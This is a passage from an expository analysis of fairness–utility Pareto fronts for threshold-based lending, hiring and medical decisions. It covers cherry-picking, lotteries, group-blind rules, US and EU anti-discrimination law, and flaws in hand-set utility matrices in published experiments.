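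In the earlier example, with probabilities spread from 0 to 1 in Group A and from 0 to 0.8 in Group B, the cut-offs on the front are all lower bounds. The most profitable way to close the gap is to refuse all of Group B and lend in Group A only to applicants with probabilities above 0.991. The bank's profit per applicant in Group A then falls from $45 to $9, and fewer than 1% of that group get a loan. Closing the gap can therefore leave both groups worse off without favouring weaker applicants over stronger ones.

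### The charge of cherry-picking

Favier and Calders call a rule "cherry-picking" if, within one group, it can select someone with a lower probability of success while passing over someone with a higher one. They illustrate it with a university that must achieve the same predictive value for women as for men. The university has admitted men leniently and women strictly, so a larger share of the admitted women succeed. To bring the women's figure down with the least extra teaching, it admits a few women who will clearly drop out, rather than lowering the cut-off for women and admitting many more of them.

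Favier and Calders prove that optimisation alone can lead to cherry-picking, which other researchers had treated as a trick that only a malicious decision maker would use. They compare groups by some measure of how well the model performs. If that measure never improves with both more correct grants and more correct refusals, there is always an optimal rule that doesn't cherry-pick. Selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates meet this condition. If the measure improves whenever the model does better within a group, as the predictive value does, then for some pair of groups and some performance objective every optimal rule cherry-picks. The only exceptions are measures that have the same value for all the most efficient rules.

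This test, applied to average utility, gives the condition that Wilms and Heitz found. Replacing a mistaken refusal with a correct grant adds v11 − v01 to the subjects' utility, and replacing a mistaken grant with a correct refusal adds v00 − v10. For the applicants with the lending matrix, these differences are 11 and 5. Both are positive, so nothing rules out cherry-picking under an egalitarian score. The two proofs use different mathematics, so their agreement is good evidence that the condition is right. Favier and Calders's proof is based on the theory of dividing a cake among people who value its parts differently.

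Favier and Calders object to such rules because the rules wrong capable members of the group and can feed prejudice. If an employer meets its fairness target by hiring the weaker of two young candidates, colleagues who think young people are lazy will see their opinion confirmed. Favier and Calders conclude that fairness should not be optimised for at all, and warn that a decision maker could defend a cherry-picking rule as "theoretically optimal".

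One reply is that the score is at fault. A hospital that switches from the gap to maximin no longer has any reason to refuse its most promising patients. This is convincing for the hospital, but it abandons equality as a goal, so someone who thinks equality matters in itself will reject it. It also doesn't help a university that must by law equalise predictive values.

The decision maker could also exclude upper bounds. In the hospital example, this removes the cherry-picking, but Group 1's average at a gap of zero is no higher than before, and the hospital refuses 91% of the group instead of 29%. A better option is for the hospital to see from the front that upper bounds start at a gap of 0.18 and choose not to reduce the gap that far.

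The disagreement is smaller than the title of Favier and Calders's paper suggests. They recommend first estimating calibrated probabilities, then openly applying a fairness policy as a separate step. Building a front from explicit cut-offs follows this approach, and anyone can see whether a cut-off is an upper bound. Training a model directly on a fairness objective can lead to the same decisions without anybody noticing. But Favier and Calders are right that a place on the front does not justify a rule, since it shows only that no other rule scores better on the two chosen scales.

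They expect cherry-picking to arise fairly often, because their proof uses a minority for which the model performs worse than for the majority, and such minorities are common. But they don't claim that cherry-picking itself is common, and measuring how often it happens would require almost perfect knowledge of everyone's p.

### Building and estimating the front

The theorem greatly reduces the number of rules to search. For each group, the decision maker tries a grid of cut-offs in both directions, calculates its own utility and the groups' averages for every combination, and discards any combination that another dominates. In the hospital example, Wilms and Heitz used 1,000 cut-offs per group, which in two directions gives 2,000 rules per group and 4 million pairs. Three groups would give 8 billion combinations, so a coarser grid or the multiplier would be more practical. In the table above,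 each λ gave both cut-offs at once.

Within a group, both parties' average utilities depend only on how many people have each p and what share of them get a grant, so the front can be worked out without knowing which features lead to which p. Two banks that use completely different information about their applicants have the same front if the distribution of p in each group is the same. Better data generally change that distribution. If 60% of a group would repay, a bank that breaks even at p = 0.909 refuses everyone when it can't tell the members apart, but lends to the 60% when it knows who would repay.

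Wilms and Heitz describe two ways to estimate the front from data. The first is to train a model that predicts p for each person and try out cut-offs on people whose outcomes are known. The second is to estimate only the distribution of p in each group and calculate the averages from it. They argue that the second is much easier, because it involves a single variable instead of a function of many features. The second method would be useful to an auditor who wants to know how far a lender is from the front but doesn't need to decide on individual loans.

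They leave open how to estimate the distribution of p, which is difficult because nobody observes p, only whether each person succeeded. The 60% base rate fits both the bank that can't tell its applicants apart and the one that knows everything, and these have very different fronts, so the estimate must still use people's features. A model's predictions can substitute for p only if they are calibrated within each group, and even then an uninformative model will place the front too low.

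### A test on census records

Wilms and Heitz compared their method with an algorithm by Liu and Vicente on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and Vicente's algorithm trains classifiers to reduce both prediction errors and the difference in selection rates between groups. It has no access to a person's group. In the two matrices, the decision maker's utility is accuracy and a group's average utility is its selection rate, so only lower bounds can lie on the front.

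For their own method, Wilms and Heitz trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people, also without group membership as an input. They then tried 100 cut-offs for each group, or 10,000 pairs, on the other 40,222 people. The resulting front dominated the one from Liu and Vicente's algorithm.

Wilms and Heitz used the group when they set the cut-offs, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because their front was also ahead at maximum accuracy, where the best cut-off is 0.5 for both groups and knowing the group doesn't help. To examine the other algorithm's decisions, they sorted people into 25 bins by estimated p and calculated the share of each bin that got a positive decision. At maximum accuracy, this share rose gradually around p = 0.5 instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

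Wilms and Heitz made the same comparison at a point where the selection rates differed by 5 percentage points. There the algorithm had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other. It never saw which group anyone belonged to, but used features that correlate with group membership instead. They expect other methods that aim for the front to arrive at group-specific thresholds too, but call this single case anecdotal.

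The size of their method's lead is less certain than the lead itself. They picked the best pairs of cut-offs on the same people they used to measure performance, which favours their method slightly, though the effect should be small with only two numbers to choose and 40,222 people. The gradual rise around the cut-off may also be partly an artefact. The bins use the logistic regression's estimates, so a classifier that applied a sharp cut-off to a different score would also show a gradual rise. Neither point affects the finding that the algorithm treated two groups differently without being given group membership.

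## Group-blind rules, randomised rules and the law

A bank with one cut-off for women and another for men can give different answers to a woman and a man with the same success probability. Anti-discrimination law often forbids this, and many decision makers don't know which group an applicant belongs to. In both cases the decision maker needs a shared rule, and the theorem that optimal rules are deterministic thresholds doesn't cover shared rules. Gupta and colleagues compared shared with group-specific rules and deterministic with randomised ones. They found that randomising can improve the front considerably, especially when everybody faces the same rule.

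### Three parties and two families of rules

Gupta and her co-authors include a social planner alongside the decision maker and the subjects. The planner judges rules by an egalitarian or maximin score but makes no decisions about individuals. The parties are supposed to look at the whole front together and then agree on a rule, which is why the paper is called *First-See-Then-Design*.

The experiments use five datasets. Two are synthetic (loan applicants and job candidates), so the researchers know each person's true p. The other three cover 1,000 German loan applications, 98,859 loan records from the lender Home Credit, and 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis. For these, a small neural network estimates p.

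One family of rules consists of lower-bound thresholds. The other makes the chance of a grant rise with p along an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

P(D = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − m))).

The midpoint m is the success probability at which a person has a 50% chance of a grant, and s sets how steeply that chance changes with the success probability. With m = 0.5, the chances are as follows.

| Steepness s | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
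|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| 10 | 12% | 73% | 95% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A very flat S-curve is almost a coin toss for everybody, and a very steep one is almost a threshold. The researchers tried 100 thresholds or midpoints between 0.01 and 0.99, and ten values of s between 0.5 and 1,000,000. The S-curves include thresholds as a limiting case, so they can't do noticeably worse than thresholds on the data used to choose the rules.

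### One number for a whole front

The paper compares fronts by their hypervolume, the area of all results that some rule on the front matches or beats, measured from a poor reference point. The earlier rule R has a profit of $130 and a fairness score of 3, and S has $100 and 6. With a reference point of $80 and 2, R covers a rectangle of 50 × 1 and S adds 20 × 3, so the hypervolume is 110. An ideal rule with R's profit and S's fairness would cover 50 × 4 = 200, so the normalised hypervolume is 110 / 200 = 0.55.

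A rule halfway between R and S, at $115 and 4.5, would raise the area to 0.66. The area grows even when new points only fill in a straight line between old ones, so it favours families with more rules. The reference point also depends on the worst results among the fronts compared, so a value of 0.26 on one dataset can't be compared with 0.18 on another.

These are the normalised hypervolumes under the egalitarian score, on the data used to choose the rules:

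| Dataset | Shared thresholds | Shared S-curves | Group-specific thresholds | Group-specific S-curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Home Credit | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Knowing the group helps far more than randomising does. On synthetic credit, group-specific thresholds reach 0.82 without a lottery, while shared S-curves reach only 0.47. Under maximin, lotteries raise no area by more than 0.02.

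Most of these differences persist on test data, but the shared German rules improve only from 0.29 to 0.31. The network for that dataset classified 98% of its training cases correctly but only 72% of its test cases, so the training front was too optimistic. When Gupta and colleagues made a repaid loan worth more to women than to men, the pattern on German credit was the same. The shared area rose from 0.47 to 0.52 and the group-specific area from 0.92 to 0.97.

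They also looked for German credit rules that were Pareto-optimal in accuracy and in the gap between true positive rates, then recalculated each party's utility under those rules. The rules covered a small part of the utility front and often fell short of it. The lender's assumed gains and losses probably explain much of this. Maximising accuracy requires a cut-off near a repayment probability of 0.5, but the lender in this experiment loses only 1% of a loan on a default, an assumption questioned in a later section. On a loan that earns 10% interest, the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 0.09.

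The lender's loss of utility also depended on the chosen idea of justice. With group-specific rules, the lender could satisfy a maximin planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but closing the egalitarian gap left it with less than 75%.

### Why a lottery can help

If an employer uses one rule with 60% probability and another with 40%, its expected utility is the weighted average of its utilities under the two rules, and the same is true for each group. The gap between the groups can be smaller than the weighted average of the gaps under the two rules, but not larger. If Group A is ahead by 2 points under one rule and Group B is ahead by 2 points under the other, using each rule with 50% probability closes the gap. Under maximin, randomising between the rules scores at least the weighted average of their two scores.

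A lottery is therefore useful where the thresholds leave a dent in the front. The employer from the earlier example, who gains 50 from a good hire and loses 2.5 on a bad one, shows how a dent can arise. Good hires gain 8 and bad ones lose 4. Let success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 in Group A and from 0 to 0.8 in Group B, with groups of the same size. A worked calculation gives these averages per candidate:

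| Shared rule | Employer | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire above 0.048 | 21.2 | 2.18 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Hire above 0.33 | 18.8 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| Hire above 0.93 | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Hire each candidate above 0.33 with 50% probability | 9.4 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Raising the cut-off beyond 0.33 at first widens the gap, because it excludes many members of Group B who would benefit from the job. The gap doesn't fall below 1.03 again until the cut-off passes 0.855. By then Group B has no jobs and the employer's utility has dropped to 3.3. The lottery reduces the gap to 0.52 without first widening it, and it is better for the employer and both groups than a cut-off of 0.93.

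But the lottery is worse for all three than hiring everybody above 0.33. It halves the gap by halving everyone's benefit, so it levels down. A maximin planner gains nothing from levelling down, which is consistent with the near absence of gains under maximin in the experiments.

### Testing the paper's conditions

According to Gupta and colleagues, lotteries extend the egalitarian front if the decision maker gains much more from a good grant than it loses on a bad one. If the two amounts are nearly equal, the deterministic and randomised fronts should coincide. Under maximin, lotteries should help only if the decision maker's interests are also misaligned with those of at least one group. Gupta and colleagues call interests misaligned when the products of matching entries in u and v add up to a negative number.

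The mathematics of mixing two rules is sound, but the step from there to these conditions is informal. The claim that unequal stakes make the slope of the front rise and fall appears in the proofs without a derivation from the matrices. In a supporting lemma, "convex" also describes a curve with a negative second derivative, which reverses the usual definition.

An experiment on the synthetic credit data supports the conditions. Lotteries brought no improvement when the lender's gain was no larger than its loss. As the gain increased, the improvement under the egalitarian score grew. Under maximin, the improvement was substantial only when interests were misaligned.

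This is a single population, and the hiring example gives a different answer. If the employer gains 10 from a good hire and loses 10 on a bad one, its best cut-off is 0.5, which gives a utility of 1.81 and a gap of 1.08. To halve the gap by raising the cut-off, it has to raise it to 0.93, which reduces its utility to 0.33. If it instead hires each candidate above 0.5 with 50% probability, it halves the gap and keeps a utility of 0.91. So a lottery can help a decision maker with equal stakes, and whether it does also depends on how p is distributed in the groups.

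The bank in the lending example, which loses ten times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, behaves as the paper predicts. With the same two distributions, it can halve the gap and still earn $36 per applicant in Group A by raising its cut-off from 0.909 to 0.951. It would earn $25 if it instead used a lottery between lending above 0.909 and lending to nobody.

A more basic problem is that the alignment test, which is meant to show whether lotteries help, depends on the arbitrary zero point of the subjects' scale. For the employer and its candidates, the total is 50 × 8 + 2.5 × 4 = 410, so their interests count as aligned. Subtracting 10 from every entry of the candidates' matrix changes nobody's preferences and no ranking of rules, but the total becomes −65 and the interests count as misaligned.

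### Lotteries and the deterministic theorem

Wilms and Heitz proved that optimal group-specific rules need no lottery, yet group-specific S-curves did better than thresholds in the experiments. Both can be true because Gupta and colleagues compared the S-curves only with lower bounds. The hiring example shows how much this matters. Each rule below closes the gap completely, so both groups have the same average:

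| Rule | Employer | Each group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds: A above 0.76, B above 0.23 | 13.9 | 1.55 |
| Lottery: everyone in A with 79% probability, B above 0.26 | 18.0 | 1.59 |
| Upper bound in A: A below 0.94, B above 0.22 | 19.2 | 1.53 |

The lottery is much better for the employer than the lower bounds, but the upper bound is better still. An S-curve can't reproduce an upper bound, because it never gives a stronger candidate a smaller chance than a weaker one. It can still lower a group's average, because it makes rejections partly random.

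This is a likely reason for the remaining group-specific gains in the experiments, but it is inferred from their design. Another possible reason is that each group had 100 thresholds but 1,000 S-curves, and a denser set of points covers more area. The first explanation fits a group-specific rule that the paper plots for German credit, in which one group faces almost a sharp threshold and the other a soft curve. Settling the matter would require repeating the experiments with upper bounds and a finer grid of thresholds.

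Shared rules, which the theorem doesn't cover, don't strictly need lotteries either if p varies continuously. The employer could divide the scale into bands a ten-thousandth wide and hire only candidates in the lower half of each band. The averages would be practically the same as if it tossed a coin for everyone. Such a rule would be absurd in practice, and an open lottery would be easier to defend. But since the rule achieves the same averages without chance, the large gains for shared S-curves reflect how restrictive a single lower cut-off is, rather than a benefit of randomness itself.

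In the hiring example, the best shared rule that closes the gap hires everyone with p between 0.09 and 0.84. It gives the employer 17.5 and each group 1.19. No shared rule that favours stronger candidates can close the gap, even with a lottery, unless it hires nobody. The rule from 0.09 to 0.84 closes it because everyone with p above 0.8 belongs to Group A. The rule doesn't use a candidate's group directly, but it uses a high p as a proxy for membership in Group A.

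Gupta and colleagues point out that a lottery based on an S-curve gives similar people similar chances, while a threshold separates two people who barely differ. But they want decision makers to explain and document where they use chance, and suggest limiting it to uncertain cases. Some applicants will still object that a person with the same record got the loan and they didn't.

### When hiding group membership hurts everyone

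Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when a regulator makes things worse by keeping group membership from an algorithm. They call each group's average loss its error. A rule is more accurate if it lowers both groups' errors and fairer if it narrows the difference between them. Their front contains every pair of errors for which no other rule is both more accurate and fairer.

The answer depends on the other information available. Liang and colleagues call this information group-balanced if the rule that is best for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. Their example is how often a borrower moves house. Frequent moves may be a good sign among people with high incomes, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among people with low incomes, who move because of evictions.

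In an invented example, half of high earners and half of low earners move often. Among high earners, 80% of those who move often repay and 20% of the rest do. Among low earners, the figures are reversed. A lender that approves only those who move often misjudges 20% of high earners and 80% of low earners, while one that approves everybody misjudges half of each group. A lender that knows each applicant's income group can misjudge only 20% of each. No group-blind rule has a lower error rate for either group, and each has a higher error rate for at least one. The informed rule also has the same error rate for both groups, so no group-blind rule is fairer.

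The information is group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other, for instance because a hospital keeps better records of its rich patients. Liang and her co-authors assume that each group's best rule is also better for the decision maker than deciding without information. They prove that withholding group membership then worsens every point on the front if and only if the information is strictly balanced. When the information is skewed, withholding group membership leaves some regulators no worse off. This may include a maximin regulator, because the rule that is best for the worse-off group may already be available without group membership.

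When the algorithm knows the group, the worse-off group has its lowest achievable error at every point on the front. The points differ only in how much the better-off group loses, so moving to a more equal point harms that group without helping the worse-off one, which is levelling down again.

Whether a regulator should withhold other information also depends on whether group membership is available. If group membership is available, withholding any other useful feature generally makes every regulator worse off. If it isn't, a regulator who cares strongly about equality may want to ban a feature that predicts well for one group and poorly for the other. In one of the paper's examples, an egalitarian regulator would rather ban a test that reduces one group's error from 50% to 0 but the other's only from 50% to 40%.

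### What American law still requires

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more without a sufficient justification. Group-specific thresholds are disparate treatment on their face. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has expressly forbidden setting different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination against credit applicants on these and other grounds, including marital status and age.

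Disparate-impact liability, by contrast, gives decision makers a reason to reduce gaps between groups. A practice with a good business reason can still incur liability if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Wilms and Heitz cite Black and colleagues' *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) as support for a legal obligation to search for such alternatives. They also describe a method by Cen and colleagues (2025) for testing whether one exists. The method requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the total amount of its training data.

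In consumer lending, the federal government has largely abandoned this obligation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule in April 2026, effective 21 July, under which ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute's text doesn't mention effects. Since 1977 the regulation had relied on congressional reports that allowed courts and agencies to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

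The rule also closes a lawful route to something like group-specific thresholds. Special purpose credit programmes let a lender offer credit to a class of people who would probably not get it under its usual standards. For-profit lenders could define that class by race or sex, but the CFPB now forbids this. In August, Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies had withdrawn 2022 guidance encouraging these programmes. The same month, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

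*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil-rights and community-development organisations sued over the CFPB rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Disparate-impact liability still exists under other laws. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, and many state laws still provide for it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in hiring under Title VII in 1971. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but an order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring these claims themselves.

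The two prohibitions can conflict. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that the rule forces them towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars. The theorem on group-specific thresholds partly supports this argument, because the way to narrow a gap with the least loss of utility to the lender usually treats the groups differently. But a lender's current rule may be well short of the Pareto front for shared rules, in which case the lender could narrow the gap without treating the groups differently or losing utility.

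### The position in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction. Its equality directives on race and sex cover employment and services such as credit. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Only narrow exceptions can justify it, and good statistics are not enough. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use actuarial data to charge women and men different premiums.

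The directives allow positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but the Court has rejected hiring rules that give women automatic and unconditional priority. A lower cut-off for every woman would therefore be legally risky.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A decision maker can justify such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The necessity requirement raises much the same question as the American search for alternatives, because a rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would serve the aim equally well.

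### A front as evidence

In a disparate-impact case, a front could show that a lender or employer had a better option. If its rule lies behind the front, another rule would have narrowed the gap without lowering its own utility, and the distance to the front measures how much narrower the gap could have been. A rule on the front helps the defence, since no alternative based on the same data does better on both scales.

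The court would need the front for shared rules, however. In the hiring example, the employer who hires above 0.048 earns 21.2 and leaves a gap of 1.16. Group-specific rules would close the gap and still earn the employer 19.2, but applying different cut-offs to the two groups is itself unlawful for employment tests. A lawful alternative is a shared cut-off of 0.33, which earns the employer 18.8 and leaves a gap of 1.03. Whether the employer has to accept an 11% loss for this smaller gap is a legal question.

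Courts also usually compare groups' selection rates, so a claimant who measures the gap in utilities would first have to defend the utility matrix. The front is calculated from estimated probabilities, so a model that underestimates one group's success could make a biased rule look efficient. It also includes only rules that use the recorded features, so a lender on the front might still have found a better rule by collecting other data. A front estimated from a sample is uncertain, and *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) addresses this uncertainty for the front of Liang and colleagues.

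The hardest cases involve rules that are group-blind only in form. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that reproduced group-specific thresholds without access to group membership, and they ask whether it should count as direct or indirect discrimination. Liang and colleagues note that a regulator could add noise to one group's data before passing them on, so that the algorithm never learns anyone's group but two people who differ only in group still have different chances. A front shows what such a procedure does to each group, and a plot of grants against p can show the hidden thresholds. A court would still have to decide whether the designer treated people differently because of their group.

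## What goes wrong when the constants are set by hand

The applicant's values of +10, −5, −1 and 0 first appeared in a 2022 lending example that, as Hertweck and colleagues wrote, "does not aim to be realistic". In 2026, Gupta and colleagues used these values in experiments on three lending datasets but combined them with very different values for the lender, which reversed the conflict of interest. The bank in the 2022 example refuses people who would gain from a loan, while the 2026 lenders want to lend to people a loan would harm.

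### The history of four numbers

Hertweck and her co-authors suggested that representatives of the applicants or experts from the social sciences and philosophy work out what each outcome is worth. In their example, they only imagined this discussion and assigned the values themselves.

Gupta and colleagues describe their values for the synthetic credit data as "inspired" by the 2022 example, those for German credit as "taken from" it, and those for Home Credit as a scaled version. The 2022 example is invented, so a reader who follows the reference won't find a survey or an estimate behind the values. Heitz worked on both papers, so the reuse was not a misreading by outsiders.

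Multiplying the applicant's values by ten for Home Credit kept the harm of a default at half the benefit of a repaid loan, but this ratio may well differ between the two sets of borrowers. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe this problem as the portability trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. A designer reuses something built for one social setting in another, where its assumptions may not hold. They warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

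The lender's numbers changed much more than the applicant's:

| Lender | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Lender's break-even | Applicant's break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 example | 10% of the loan | 100% of the loan | 0.909 | 0.3125 |
| 2026, German credit | 10% of the loan | 1% of the loan | 0.091 | 0.3125 |
| 2026, Home Credit | 80% of the loan | 0.1% of the loan | 0.001 | 0.3125 |
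| 2026, synthetic credit | 28.5 | 0.44 | 0.015 | 0.3125 |

The lender's gain on German credit and Home Credit varies from loan to loan, so these two rows are worked examples. The German credit row assumes a one-year loan at 10% interest. For Home Credit, the paper's formula adds up 15 years of monthly payments and subtracts the loan, so the row assumes monthly payments of 1% of the loan.

### How the conflict reversed

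With the synthetic credit constants, the lender profits on average from anyone whose chance of repaying is above 1.5%. The table compares this lender with the 2022 bank, on a $10,000 loan, and with the applicant.

| Success probability p | Gain for the 2022 bank | Gain for the synthetic credit lender | Gain for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −$8,900 | +2.5 | −3.4 |
| 0.60 | −$3,400 | +17.0 | +4.6 |
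| 0.95 | +$450 | +27.1 | +10.2 |

At p = 0.60, the applicant wants a loan, which the 2022 bank would refuse and the 2026 lender would grant. At p = 0.10, the applicant would probably regret a loan. The 2022 bank would refuse it, but the 2026 lender would still grant it. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 2026 lender lends to 98% of applicants, and about half of its borrowers default.

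To raise the applicants' average utility, a regulator would have to ask the first lender to approve more people and the second to approve fewer. The advice for a disadvantaged group is also reversed, because raising its selection rate makes its members worse off on average if their chances of repaying are mostly below 0.3.

Some real lenders may be in the second position, for instance if they charge high fees and recover most of their money from defaulters. But this depends on each lender's accounts, and Gupta and colleagues had none from the lenders in their data.

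### A loss of 1% and some unclear signs

Gupta and colleagues say that both the lender's and the applicant's constants for German credit come from the 2022 example. In that example, a default costs the bank the whole loan, but in their paper it costs 1% of the loan, which means the lender recovers 99% of the money from people who don't repay. They give no reason for this figure, and it may be a mistake.

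The difference affects Gupta and colleagues' results. With success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the German credit lender in the table could raise its cut-off from 0.091 to 0.3125, the best rule for applicants, and lose only 6% of its utility. For the 2022 bank, the same cut-off would turn a profit of $45 per applicant into a loss of $1,912. Gupta and colleagues found that the German credit lender loses only about 2% of its maximum utility under a maximin planner, but this probably depends a lot on the 1%.

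The signs of the decision maker's losses are also inconsistent. The paper contains two formulas for the decision maker's utility. One subtracts the entry for a mistaken grant, so losses must be positive numbers, and the other adds it, so they must be negative. The entries for hiring, German credit and Home Credit are positive, while those for synthetic credit and sepsis are negative. With the wrong formula, a lender would profit from defaults and lend to everyone. The published code should show how each entry was used. A front calculated with the wrong sign would still look normal, so a reader could easily miss the error.

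Another problem with the synthetic credit numbers is that the ratio of 64 between the lender's gain and loss is arbitrary. The loss is a tenth of the average loan and is printed as −0.4431, so the average loan must be −4.431. The gain of 28.5473 is the average loan times the average duration times the interest rate, so the average duration must also be negative if the interest rate is positive. The simulation measures age from a baseline of 35 years, and it evidently measures loans and durations from baselines too, so a negative loan is a loan below the baseline. But multiplying two such averages doesn't give the interest on a loan, and a different baseline for duration would change the gain without changing the loss.

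### How much depends on the harm of a default

The −5 for a default is probably the least certain of the applicant's values. A default leaves the applicant with debt and a damaged credit record, which explains why the value is negative but not why it is −5. If the value is −h instead and the other three stay the same, the applicant's break-even probability is h / (h + 11).

The table shows the effect of changing h, again with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The third column is the share of applicants who could expect to gain from a loan that the 2022 bank would refuse.

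| Harm of a default | Applicant's break-even | Share in dispute | Applicants' average, cut-off 0.909 | Applicants' average, cut-off 0.3125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.43 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 26% | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 9% | 0.25 | −7.35 |

If an applicant loses 5 points by defaulting, a cut-off of 0.3125 is best for applicants. If the loss is 20 points, that cut-off is worse for them than the one that maximizes the bank's profit. At 110, the same cut-off is best for both the bank and the applicants. Above 110, even this cautious bank lends to people who can expect to be worse off.

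The other constants matter too, though usually less. If a repaid loan were worth 5 points instead of 10, the applicant's break-even probability would rise from 0.31 to 0.45. If a good applicant lost 10 points by being refused instead of 1, the break-even probability would fall from 0.31 to 0.20. Gupta and colleagues compare whole groups, so all four values affect the fairness score. The constants drop out of the score when the analyst compares only people who would repay.

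### Patients who can never gain

The matrices for patients with sepsis show a different kind of mistake. Each cell lists the hospital's value first and the patient's second.

| Hospital (u) / patient (v) | Survives (Y = 1) | Dies (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator (D = 1) | 160 / 100 | −30 / −40 |
| No ventilator (D = 0) | 40 / 100 | −10 / −20 |

A patient with survival probability p can expect to gain

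p(100 − 100) + (1 − p)(−40 + 20) = 20p − 20

from a ventilator. This is never positive, while the hospital's expected gain of 140p − 20 is positive above p = 0.143. According to these matrices, the best rule for patients is to ventilate nobody, and the hospital ventilates almost everybody for its own benefit.

An egalitarian score, which favors the smallest gap between the groups' average utilities, gives a stranger result. Suppose 90% of Group A and 80% of Group B survive. If the hospital ventilates nobody, the average utilities are 88 and 76, a gap of 12. Ventilating everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B lowers Group A's average to 86 and the gap to 10, the smallest any rule can achieve. The fairest rule by this score is therefore to ventilate only the healthier group.

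Most of this gap comes from differences in survival that, in this model, the hospital can't influence. Hertweck and colleagues would not count these differences, because they define the subject's utility as only what a person gains or loses through the decision. On that definition, death with a ventilator is worth −20 and every other outcome is worth 0. Ventilating nobody now closes the gap completely, even though no patient's preferences have changed.

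### Decisions that change the outcome

The mistake is to use the same survival probability with and without treatment. Let p₁ be the chance of survival with a ventilator and p₀ the chance without one. The expected gains from ventilation are then

patient: 140p₁ − 120p₀ − 20

hospital: 190p₁ − 50p₀ − 20.

Here are two invented patients:

| | Survival without ventilator | Survival with ventilator | Patient's gain | Hospital's gain |
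|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 50% | 70% | +18 | +88 |
| Second patient | 90% | 90% | −2 | +106 |

Only the first patient benefits from a ventilator. With one ventilator available, the hospital would give it to the second patient, and any rule that favours patients with a higher chance of survival would have the same result.

The hospital prefers the second patient because its matrix assigns 160 to survival with a ventilator and 40 to survival without one. Gupta and colleagues explain that survival is especially valuable when the hospital achieves it by intervening. But the matrix doesn't distinguish patients saved by the ventilator from those who would have survived without it. With these values, the hospital would ventilate a patient even if doing so cut their chance of survival from 50% to 24%.

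Wilms and Heitz avoid this problem in their medical example, where Y = 1 means the patient has the disease and Y = 0 means they don't. This is already settled when the doctor decides on the treatment. Their threshold theorem requires Y to be independent of the decision in this way. If treatment changes the outcome, two patients with the same p₁ can have different values of p₀, so a cut-off in one probability can't separate those who benefit from those who don't.

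Y could instead stand for whether the ventilator would save the patient, which is fixed in advance, but this would help only partly. Besides the patients a ventilator would save, some would survive either way, some would die either way, and a ventilator might kill a few who would otherwise have lived. A two-by-two matrix can't give each of these four types its own value. Also, nobody can observe a patient's type, because each patient either gets a ventilator or doesn't.

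The same difficulty arises with any decision intended to change the outcome. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that wants to give extra tuition to students whom the tuition would help pass an exam. If the school selects those most likely to pass, it will spend the money on students who would have passed anyway. In lending, Y describes what the applicant would do with a loan, so refusing the loan doesn't change Y, but the loan's terms can. A bank that charges more interest gains more from a repaid loan but may also make repayment less likely.

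### Choosing numbers to produce a conflict

Gupta and colleagues say they scaled the hiring constants so that neither party's utility would dominate and the front would not be trivial. They also chose the sepsis values to "induce meaningful performance-fairness trade-offs".

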